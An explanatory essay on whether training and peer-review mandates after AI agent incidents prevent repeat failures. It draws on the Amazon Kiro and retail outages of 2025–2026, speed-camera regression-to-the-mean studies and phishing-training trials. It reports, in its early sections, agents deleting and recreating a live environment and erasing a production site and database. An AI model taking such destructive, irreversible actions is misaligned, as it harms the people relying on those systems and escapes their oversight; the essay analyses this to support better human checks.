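# Do training and review mandates after an incident reduce failures of AI agents?

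## What companies order after an AI agent fails

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or changing files. Programmers use agents to write code, repair faults and change the settings of live services, and occasionally an agent takes down a service or deletes something that people needed. The organisation often responds by requiring training for staff who use the tool, a second person's approval before certain work goes ahead, or both. Whether either requirement makes another failure less likely depends as much on people as on software, and much of the relevant research comes from other fields.

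### The Cost Explorer disruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025 a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, what they are spending. The event drew little notice until February 2026, when the Financial Times published an account based on four people familiar with it. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the settings and services on which the tool ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the paper that this was one of at least two outages in recent months in which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The technology news site GeekWire described the dispute that followed the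 report.

In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed the disruption on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and wrote that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the event was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. A role is a named set of permissions given to any person or program working under it. An AWS spokesperson told the trade publication The Stack that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected".

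The two sides disagree less than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. On the December event, TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Both accounts can be true, because the agent could have planned the deletion and an overly broad role could have allowed it, so the choice between "user error" and "AI error" is mostly about who should take the blame.

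Amazon mentions "numerous safeguards" introduced after the incident and names one, "mandatory peer review for production access". (Production is the live system that customers use.) Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, which relays a Financial Times report, lists staff training alongside peer review and attributes both to the company. Neither Amazon's own post nor AWS's later statement to Techzine mentions training. Who had to take it, what it taught and how long it lasted are not public. Amazon confirmed the peer review, but The Stack noted that AWS had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers agents' access to production.

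An agent-related failure is harm or disruption that an agent's action or advice helped cause, regardless of who is blamed. The Cost Explorer disruption qualifies even by Amazon's account, which called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not deny it. Such failures also happen outside Amazon. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Nolan (2026) described in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated real systems as safe to delete, and it erased the live site and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He later wrote that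 by letting the agent make and execute the changes from end to end, he had removed the safety checks that should have stopped it.

Grigorev could draw the lesson for himself, but a company with thousands of engineers has to instruct its staff. A post-incident mandate is a compulsory measure that a company introduces because of a failure. A training mandate requires staff to take training in using the tool safely, and relies on them remembering it at the right moment, perhaps months later. Added review requires them to have another person check a change or action before it goes ahead, and relies on that person noticing what the first one missed.

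### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's second episode is harder to pin down, because the company and the press disagree about whether there was a mandate at all.

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that an outage on 2 March showed shoppers wrong delivery times and led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that one on 5 March led to another 6.3 million lost orders. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which locked customers out of checkout, prices and account information for six hours.

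The retail technology group discussed the outages at its weekly operations meeting on 10 March. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the Financial Times's reporting on internal briefs and emails. Amazon had noted a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning how far the damage from one fault spreads, and had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had reportedly written that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the document prepared for the meeting, and that the later one no longer included the reference to generative AI.

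Amazon rejects most of this. In a second rebuttal, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. Only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, it wrote, and none had involved AI-written code. In that one case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that "an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company had since "updated internal guidance". (Where the post now has "an AI tool", Roytburg quotes it as having "an agent". If the word was right, the incident is an agent-related failure by way of advice.)

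Canadian Occupational Safety gives a third version, citing internal documents that several outlets had reported on. It describes a temporary 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers changing those systems must get additional approvals, document their changes more fully and pass automated reliability checks. This might reconcile the other two versions, though this is a guess. A rule that covers every critical change, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, is not a new requirement specifically for engineers using AI tools, so Amazon's denial could be literally correct even if its engineers needed more approvals than before. Amazon's statement to the magazine addresses the meeting and the sign-off rule, but the magazine quotes nothing from it about the reset.

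If outages became rarer over the following months, an outsider who relied on the wrong account could credit a rule that nobody was following. If the Financial Times is right, the improvement should appear mainly in AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. If the reset took place as described, the improvement should appear on the 335 systems, with or without AI. If Amazon's post is the whole story, there was no new review, and the improvement has some other cause.

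The records needed to answer this question are private. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has broad and significant customer impact. Its list of summaries covers eighteen events since 2011, the latest in October 2025, and does not include the Cost Explorer disruption. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* mentions an internal AWS report on the cause of the December disruption, but the company never shared that report publicly.

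### Four links between an incident and its prevention

For a mandate to prevent the next failure, four things have to hold in turn:

1. The investigators identify the cause correctly.
2. The measure reaches the people whose work could produce the failure again.
3. Those people act differently because of it.
4. The different act is one that prevents the failure.

A mandate prevents a repeat failure only if every link in the chain holds, so it can fail more often than not even when each link is fairly reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four links holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones have held. The mandate then prevents 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the failures that would otherwise recur. If one link drops to 20% and the other three stay at 80%, the mandate prevents about 10%.

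Amazon has a written method for finding the cause of a failure, called Correction of Error, which AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* explains to customers. Investigators use the "five whys", asking why the problem happened, then why that cause occurred, and so on until they have the whole chain of events. If they find "human error", they should keep going and ask why the error was possible, since it may point to a missing check or fail-safe. In the worked example, a typing mistake causes a problem, the mistake got through because nothing validated the input, and nothing validated the input because the software lacked that feature. Most of the resulting tasks concern validation, and none is training for the person who made the mistake.

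Other Amazon guidance is more accepting of training. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists bad habits in investigations, including naming only human error "and not providing any training or automation" that could prevent it. Under that wording, training is as acceptable a response as automation.

A more basic objection is to the search for errors itself. *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, points out that large software systems are full of undetected defects even when they are running well, so a defect can be only part of the explanation for an outage. Similarly, the working practice that preceded an incident may have succeeded on nearly every other occasion. Changing it usually means adding a constraint, which people may get around in ways that carry their own dangers. The fourth link can then fail because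 the remedy raises the risk. The post doesn't count how often this happens. Its first point hardly needs counts, though, and it applies directly to the December incident, because nobody outside Amazon knows how many times engineers had let Kiro work under a broad role without harm.

To prevent another failure, training must reach the people who could cause it and change how they act, and AI agents make both difficult. Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Techzine, so training only the team behind one outage would miss nearly everybody who could cause the next. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which some 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells code-scanning software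 and has an interest in such a finding. Even so, the results suggest that a course whose main message is that AI makes mistakes may change little, because most developers seem to believe that already.

### Would training or peer review have caught the role?

In the December case, public information answers only the first two of the five whys. According to the Financial Times, Cost Explorer failed because the agent deleted its environment. The agent could do so because the engineer's role allowed it. Amazon has not publicly explained why the role allowed more than anyone expected.

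Training looks like a weak remedy for that cause. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer presumably did not know about them, and general instruction on the limits of AI would not have revealed them. A more specific course might have helped. According to Techzine's summary, Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treats its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gives them the same permissions. An engineer who had learned this and checked the role before every session with Kiro could have spotted the problem, but a busy engineer could easily forget to check. Training could also teach engineers to keep Kiro's default setting, which AWS says makes it request authorisation before it acts. It is not known whether the engineer in December had switched that setting off or had approved the request without much thought.

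The case for peer review depends on what Amazon means by "peer review for production access". It could mean that a colleague examines a role before an engineer receives it. That would address the cause Amazon named, but only if the colleague noticed an excess permission that everyone else had missed. It could also mean that a colleague approves each change to the live system. Added review is most likely to help in this case, because another engineer could be expected to question a proposal to delete and rebuild something customers were using, even without knowing anything about roles.

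However, approval by a second person was already the normal practice, according to the sources in Techzine's summary, though the engineers in these two cases did not need it and went ahead without it. Making the check mandatory changes little if a broad role still lets an engineer, or an agent acting for one, proceed alone. The rule becomes reliable when the system blocks unapproved changes, and much of the protection then comes from narrower permissions, which are a different kind of remedy. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all.

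Review also works only if reviewers read the code. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code-review software, described AI-generated code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's database. A reviewer would spot a planned deletion more easily than a flaw like that. On balance, a system that blocked each change until someone approved it would probably have prevented the December disruption, while training probably would not have.

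The case for both remedies is weaker in the March wiki incident. The engineer followed bad advice, and none of the code was AI-written, so a sign-off rule for "AI-assisted changes" might not have applied. Even if it had, the senior engineer would have needed to know that the wiki page was out of date to catch the error. Training in how to question an agent's sources might have helped somewhat. But the cause Amazon emphasised was that its systems "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than they should have, and training and review don't limit the impact of errors they miss.

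The reasoning above rests on individual cases, which are a poor substitute for measurement. There appears to be no published evaluation of a training or review mandate for agent tools, from Amazon or anyone else, although companies may have internal figures. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) made public a memo to Amazon's software engineers that illustrates the difficulty of measuring such effects. The memo recommends judging engineers' use of AI by long-term outcomes, but says these can arrive late and be "hard to isolate from other trends". It also says the company has sometimes fallen back on counts of AI usage or code changes, which it calls deeply flawed. A mandate's effect on outages is hard to measure for the same reasons. Counts of staff who finished a course, or of changes that carry a second signature, are equally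 poor substitutes because they show only that people complied.

Nothing in the reports suggests that Amazon left comparable systems without the extra approvals during the 90-day reset. The reset was therefore not an experiment in the strict sense, although Canadian Occupational Safety calls it "a large-scale experiment" in putting human checks back into AI-accelerated development. If the 335 systems had run smoothly until June, the approvals might have been the reason, but after four severe incidents in one week the site could well have returned to normal whatever the company ordered.

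## Why failures fall after a bad period whatever is done

Companies order training or extra review when failures have been unusually frequent or serious. Such a period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing is done, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Comparing failures before and after a mandate will therefore usually overstate its benefit, and a mandate that does nothing will usually appear to help.

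### A worked example with 400 teams

Suppose a company has 400 equally careful teams, and each averages one agent-related failure a quarter. If failures happen independently and at random, the number a team has in any one quarter follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind. With an average of one, the probability of exactly k failures is e⁻¹/k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (with 0! equal to 1). That comes to 36.8% for no failures, 36.8% for one and 18.4% for two, which leaves 8.0% for three or more. A typical quarter then looks like this:

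| Failures in the quarter | Teams | Failures in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147 | 0 |
| 1 | 147 | 147 |
| 2 | 74 | 147 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 106 |
| All | 400 | 400 |

Managers send the 32 worst teams on an agent-safety course. These teams had 106 failures last quarter, or 3.3 each. The course has no effect, but in the next quarter the teams return to their long-run average of one failure each. Failures per trained team have fallen by (3.3 − 1) ÷ 3.3, or 70%.

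Over the same two quarters, the 147 teams that began with no failures have risen to an average of one. The company is unlikely to notice, because it didn't send those teams on a course. It still has about 400 failures a quarter. The same thing happens when a company trains only the employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email. In either case, a randomly chosen control group would show that the training didn't cause the improvement, because the people left untrained would improve just as much.

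The example assumes that the teams differ only by chance. In practice some of the 32 teams would have riskier work or worse habits than the rest, and their failures would fall less. The Empirical Bayes method allows for this. It estimates how many failures a team would have had without the course by taking a weighted average of the team's own count and the average for similar teams. The more the teams differ for reasons other than chance, the more weight a team's own count gets. If the right weights were one-third for its own count and two-thirds for the group, a team with three failures could expect (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1), or about 1.7, in the next quarter. That is a drop of 44% without the course, so only an average below 1.7 across many such teams would be evidence that the course helped.

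A single organisation can make the same mistake if it introduces a mandate just after a bad period and credits the mandate with any improvement. Amazon was likely, but not certain, to have fewer incidents in the weeks after its run of them in March. If something lasting had changed, such as the amount of AI-assisted code going into the shop, incidents could have stayed at the higher level, and a fall would then be stronger evidence that the mandate worked. One week's figures are not enough to tell whether such a change had happened.

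### How researchers corrected the figures for speed cameras

Road-safety researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and British speed cameras are a well-documented case. By 2004, the guidelines for a new fixed camera required at least four fatal or serious accidents per kilometre in the previous three years (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004, *Costing lives or saving lives*). In June that year, a minister said that deaths and serious injuries at camera sites had fallen by 40% (Hansard, 2004). The evaluation behind that figure allowed for the long-term national trend but not for regression to the mean.

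Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for a motoring charity, pointed out that officials often chose camera sites based on crashes in much the same years that evaluators later used as the "before" period. A run of bad luck could therefore lead officials to install a camera and also raise the baseline used to judge it. A later official evaluation estimated the size of this bias at 216 urban sites. Mountain and colleagues did the same for 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit, as did statisticians at Newcastle University for mobile cameras in two parts of northern England. The Newcastle work appears in York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025).

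| Cameras | What researchers counted | Fall before correction | Fall after correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 fixed urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 38.9% | 23.5% | Allsop |
| 164 mobile urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 51.6% | 17.6% | Allsop |
| 62 fixed sites, 30 mph roads | Fatal and serious accidents | 34% | 11% | Mountain and colleagues |
| 56 mobile sites, Northumbria | Casualties | 32% | 7% | York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership |
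| 22 mobile sites, North Yorkshire | Casualties | 28% | 20% | York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership |

(In the top two rows the uncorrected figure already allows for the national trend. In the others it is the raw fall, and the correction removes the trend as well.)

The uncorrected fall is a poor guide to the corrected one. Northumbria had a larger uncorrected fall than North Yorkshire, but its cameras seem to have had about a third of the effect.

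Regression to the mean distorts before-and-after comparisons most when the events are rare. After allowing for the national trend, Mountain and colleagues attributed to it about 5 percentage points of a 30% fall in all injury accidents, but about 18 points of a 29% fall in fatal and serious ones. The serious accidents were roughly a sixth as common, and chance changes a small count by a larger proportion. The remaining 11% fall in serious accidents could also have been due to chance, since the margin of error ran from a 26% fall to a 9% rise. Severe outages caused by agents are presumably rarer still in any one team, so a before-and-after figure for them deserves even less trust.

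The size of the correction is open to dispute. The Empirical Bayes method needs a group of similar sites for comparison, and the analysis of the 216 urban sites used ordinary main roads in six counties. Allsop thought this made the correction too large, because engineers and police officers who knew the local roads had chosen the camera sites. Those sites were probably more dangerous than average all along, so less of their bad record was luck.

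Some of Allsop's own evidence avoids that difficulty. Several local partnerships supplied figures for the three years before the "before" period. Between the two periods, serious collisions or casualties at their camera sites rose from 757 to 910, when the national trend would have reduced them to about 681. The "before" figure was thus about a third too high before anybody installed a camera, which made the cameras look more effective than they were. Allsop still concluded that cameras reduce deaths and serious injuries at their sites by 15% to 50%, depending on the type of camera and road. A newer Newcastle study of 50 mobile sites in York and North Yorkshire found a 36% fall in casualties after correction.

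The correction was slow to become routine. In 2010, Transport Scotland began publishing annual bulletins on more than 400 camera sites. It later acknowledged that the bulletins had not yet accounted for trend or regression to the mean.

### What else changes after an incident

Besides chance, the number of failures depends on exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could produce a failure, and exposure often changes. Mountain and colleagues attributed a 25% fall in injury accidents to cameras, but 5 percentage points of that fall came from drivers taking other routes, and some of the accidents may have moved to those routes. After an outage, engineers may likewise give an agent less to do. Failures then drop even though each action is as dangerous as before, and the mandate looks more effective than it is. Growing use has the opposite effect. If a company pushes its developers to use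 AI more, as Amazon has, failures may hold steady while the risk per action halves, and the mandate will seem to have had no effect even if it helped.

Dividing failures by the number of agent actions removes much of this bias. It does not help if engineers withhold only the risky jobs from the agent, because the failure rate then falls too. An approval rule can also make the agent so tedious to use that people go back to working by hand. The drop in use is then a real effect of the rule, but the mistakes people make by hand should also be counted.

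Changes in reporting can raise or lower the number of recorded failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson thinks many failures go unreported as a result. Compulsory training for whoever caused an outage may well feel like blame. If engineers respond by not reporting smaller failures, the recorded count falls and the mandate looks more effective than it is. If the incident instead makes everyone more alert and more willing to report, the count rises and a good mandate looks harmful.

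Outages that customers notice are harder to hide, but their labels can still change, as the two reported versions of Amazon's March document suggest. A count of Amazon's AI-related incidents would depend on which version the company followed.

Companies also tend to order several remedies at once. Amazon's reported 90-day reset combined extra approvals with fuller documentation and automated checks. A fall in outages might fairly reflect the whole package, but anyone who credits the approvals alone will overstate their effect, provided the other measures helped at all. (If one of them did harm, the approvals would look worse than they were.)

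Researchers can sometimes separate the effects of remedies afterwards. In a West London trial that Allsop describes, main roads with both speed cameras and red-light cameras had 226 fewer fatal or serious collisions over three years than expected from the rest of London. Allsop subtracted about 36 that the red-light cameras had prevented and about 75 extra collisions on lesser roads nearby, which left about 115 for the speed cameras. Allsop could subtract the red-light cameras' share because collisions caused by running a red light are a distinct type. Remedies for agents often overlap more. Either peer review or a narrower role might have stopped the deletion behind the Cost Explorer disruption, so the type of failure would not show which had worked.

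The effect of a new model version is even harder to separate from that of the course. The nearest equivalent on the roads is safer cars, which, according to Allsop, contributed a great deal to the general fall in casualties. Cars improve gradually, and national statistics show the trend. But a company can switch every engineer to a new model in one day, perhaps in the same month as the course, and there are no national statistics on agent failures for comparison. The course then gets the credit if the new model makes fewer mistakes, and the blame if the model fails in unfamiliar ways or engineers trust it with more dangerous work.

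These biases multiply, because the recorded number of failures is the number of actions, times the failures per action, times the share of failures reported. In an invented example, engineers let an agent perform 100,000 actions before a course, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and staff report 80% of the failures, which makes 80 reports. After the course, use drops by a fifth to 80,000 actions, a new model lowers the failure rate by a fifth to 0.8 in 1,000, and nervous staff report only 60% of the failures. That makes 64 failures and about 38 reports. The number of reports has more than halved, although neither the course nor regression to the mean contributed to the fall.

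### Whether organisations learn from failure

Some of the improvement after a failure may still be real, since a failure can prompt an organisation to find and remove a cause. In *Failing to Learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) argued that organisations learn more from failures than from successes, based on the history of orbital rockets. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Using logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an outcome depends on other quantities, they found that organisations that had already failed were less likely to fail again. They also estimated that organisations still had 89% of the knowledge gained from failures a year later, compared with 34% of the knowledge gained from successes.

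Desai illustrated the finding with two space shuttle flights in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). When a piece of insulation broke off Atlantis and damaged a booster, the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. When insulation broke off Columbia, the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost, and a major inquiry recommended 29 changes to NASA's operations, communications and management. Most companies mean much less than this by a training mandate.

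The launch study avoids the simplest form of the error because it does not compare one bad spell with the months after it, but it may contain a subtler one. Bennett and Snyder list the study among several that predict the next outcome from two running totals, successes so far and failures so far. Between one failure and the next, the total of failures stays the same while the total of successes climbs, and the stretch ends in a failure by definition. Within each stretch, having more past successes therefore appears to go with failing. If the true risk never changes, the regression has to offset this apparent rise in risk, which it does by making past failures appear protective.

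Bennett and Snyder showed this with simulated histories of 1,000 attempts each, in which every attempt had the same 1% risk, so nobody was learning. Most of these histories still showed statistically significant "learning from failure". Running totals also make the usual significance tests too lenient. In data on American liver transplants, they again found learning with the standard method, but only about half as much as in comparable random data. They also analyzed more than 111,000 transplants with a method that avoids running totals, and found that a death within a day of one operation was followed by a slightly higher risk at the next. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

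This work won a prize in 2026. According to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, the prize committee judged that the flaw had shaped the conclusions of an entire literature. Bennett and Snyder were more careful. They did not rerun the launch data, and they noted that the adjustments in individual studies might reduce the problem. Their transplant test looked back over at most ten operations, and centres averaged one about every nine days, so the test would mostly miss lessons that took more than three months to put into practice. The launch result is therefore weak evidence of learning, though it has not been refuted.

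The effects of even thorough repairs can fade. The Space Review recounts how the loss of a Delta rocket in 1986 led special teams to inspect the wiring of existing boosters and to develop new procedures and tools. Twelve years later, the same type of wiring fault destroyed another rocket.

Who decides on the remedy may also matter. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, compared carmakers' voluntary recalls in the United States between 1966 and 1999 with recalls that outsiders forced on them. Voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than forced ones did, partly because companies learned less deeply from recalls they had not chosen. This is some reason to doubt a mandate that staff merely tolerate. But carmakers that recall cars voluntarily may be more careful to begin with, and a regulator's order to a company differs from a company's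 order to its engineers.

A study of drug companies measured how they behaved after a serious error, which is closer to what a mandate is supposed to change. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on companies that had introduced drugs in the United States. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Afterwards they applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. This caution then faded, for reasons including staff turnover, new executives and complacency after a quiet period. The researchers argue that the activities that replaced it led to further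 errors.

Chance recovery is a less obvious explanation here, because the reported changes are in how much the companies tested, published and patented, and a lucky year would not obviously alter those. It is still possible, because if errors tend to happen when a company has been testing unusually little, as the theory implies, some of the later increase in testing would be a return to normal. The increases in testing and publishing also do not by themselves show that failures fell.

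If the pattern is real, it creates another bias. Engineers are likely to be more careful for a while after an outage, whether or not they take a course. A company that compares the quarter before its mandate with the quarter after will attribute that caution to the mandate, and will stop counting failures before the caution fades.

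## Training people who failed a phishing test

Security researchers have trained some of the people who failed a phishing test, left others untrained, and counted the later mistakes of both groups. Nobody appears to have done the same with AI agents. Phishing means sending fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations to see who falls for them. An employee who clicks the link lands on a web page that explains the mistake and how to avoid the next one, which specialists call embedded training. Because the organisations keep sending test emails, researchers can see whether the page helped.

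A company that trains engineers after an agent-related failure hopes for the same result, so this is the closest parallel with good evidence, though an imperfect one. Criminals write phishing emails to deceive, whereas an agent that asks permission to delete something is not normally trying to fool anyone. An engineer working with an agent may also have longer to think than someone clicking on a link. The trials count clicks on imitation emails, not real break-ins. But a large employer can record hundreds of these clicks in a month, while serious agent failures are presumably too rare in most companies to study this way.

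Most large organisations also require a general security course every year, often to satisfy regulators or insurers. The equivalent for AI agents would be a course for everyone who uses one, whether or not they have caused a failure.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of phishing tests in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre. The data covered 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. The centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole period. About once a month, everyone received one of ten test emails. In four groups, anyone who clicked a link in one saw a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email that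 had fooled the person. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page that did not mention phishing.

On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a reduction of about an eighth from the control group's rate of nearly 14%. After adjustment for the emails used, the month and each person's earlier failures, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a margin of error from 5% to 14%. The benefit was probably real, but small. If training cut agent-related failures by the same eighth, a company with eight a year would have seven, a difference it couldn't distinguish from chance.

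The average improvement of 1.7 points understates the training page's effect on the people who saw it, because the training groups also included employees who had not yet clicked and so had not seen the page. About 10% of all employees had clicked by the end of the first month, and 56% by the end of the eighth. If the share rose steadily, roughly 30% of the training groups had already seen a page when an average later test arrived. An improvement of five or six points among those people would be enough to produce the overall average. This is a rough estimate, but it means that the trial does not show training to be nearly useless for the people who receive it. The overall effect was small partly because employees received training only after they clicked. Hundreds of them avoided seven emails in a row and received no embedded training until they clicked on the eighth.

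The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. A message about enrolling for staff benefits, a similar subject to the holiday policy, fooled 7.6%. An organisation that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by more than nine-tenths even if nobody had learned anything. An AI agent's failure rate can likewise fall because engineers give it different tasks, even if training had no effect.

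Ho and colleagues also examined the compulsory annual course, which dealt largely with phishing and similar tricks. No group went without it, so they compared employees by how long ago they had taken it, which depended on when they joined. If the course teaches something that fades, people who took it last month should do better than people who took it ten months ago, but the study found no such pattern. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, which is not a significant change and is a slight decrease rather than the expected increase. People who were overdue for the course did no worse than those who had just finished it.

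This comparison would not detect a permanent benefit. However, earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that employees' security quiz scores returned to their old level within four or five months, so a permanent effect on behaviour seems unlikely.

### Most people closed the page

The effect is small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and 37% to 51% of all sessions, depending on the type of page, had a recorded time of zero, though some browsers may have blocked the timer. Employees reached the end and pressed the button to confirm it in only 24% of sessions. They completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so the low rate was not simply due to their growing tired of the exercise. By contrast, volunteers in one of the early laboratory studies spent 15 minutes on their training, which may be why such studies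 tended to find large benefits.

The odds of clicking later were 19% lower among people who had finished an interactive exercise than among people who had received one but not finished it. The exercise may have caused this, or people who finish may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished a plain text page did no better than those who abandoned it. They argue that if finishing were only a sign of a careful person, it should have predicted fewer clicks in both cases.

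The argument is reasonable but not decisive. Employees could finish a text page by scrolling down and pressing a button, but they had to answer every question to finish the exercise. With the general versions, they completed 33% of text sessions and 16% of exercise sessions. The people who finished the exercise were therefore a smaller group and probably more conscientious. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the benefit would extend to everyone else.

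They also found that each additional text page a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Selection is an even more likely explanation here, because only people who keep clicking can complete several pages.

### Whether the lesson or the reminder helps

An earlier and longer trial found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which each received eight test emails. The company showed a randomly chosen half a training page if they entered a password or opened a harmful attachment. That half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and entered a password or opened a harmful attachment 2,730 times, against 2,155.

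A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The page may have reassured people. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this is weak evidence. A course on agents could reassure engineers in a similar way if it dwells on how many safeguards the company has.

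The same trial also tested warnings, which did not rely on employees remembering a lesson. A third of the staff saw a short warning above each test email, and they clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in the third who saw no warning. That is a drop of nearly two-thirds, in a trial where training did not reduce clicks at all. A longer warning that gave reasons did about as well as the short one. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of warnings, because the company put them only on its test emails, and employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

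Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out which part of embedded training is effective. A Swiss company with around 60,000 employees randomly divided 4,554 of them into nine groups and sent each person three test emails over six weeks. Some groups saw a training page immediately after entering their login details on the fake website, and others received a link to it the next morning. Some groups also received a stern email, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. People in the control group did not learn that they had failed.

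The table shows what happened to people who fell for at least one of the three emails.

| What people received after failing | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page next day | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Stern email, no page | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Training page at once and stern email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Every form of response did significantly better than no response. But the stern email, which taught nothing about phishing, worked as well as the training page, and adding the page to the email did not help significantly more. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists, not from the lesson. Their interviews with 20 employees who had failed at least two tests support this. Most had closed the page as soon as they understood what it was. The few who read it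 said they already knew the rules but had been going through their email too quickly to apply them.

The experiment does not quite prove the point, since no group received a plain reminder. The stern email also included a threat and involved the manager, and either could have made people more careful. The comparison does show that the page's content added little or nothing that a trial of this size could detect.

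A reminder effect would also help explain why the trials disagree. The 2024 tests came a few weeks apart, those at UC San Diego Health about a month apart, and those in the 2021 trial about two months apart on average. Training helped clearly in the first trial, a little in the second and not at all in the third, as you would expect if its main effect is a few weeks of extra alertness. The trials differed in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds for AI agents, the effect of a single course after an outage would wear off long before the next outage, and a short note every few weeks might do as much good as the course.

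Baillon, De Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, found more encouraging results in a field experiment with over 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Giving staff information about phishing substantially reduced the share who later gave away their password, and so did sending them a simulated attack. Doing both worked no better than doing one. This also fits the idea that people mainly need to be reminded of the danger, although it shows that information can do that too.

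### A null result with few untrained people

Some companies train people before they make a mistake. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company who took a compulsory course and then received one test email within three months. About half of the trained employees watched video lectures, and the other half also did interactive exercises. A control group took the course only after the study.

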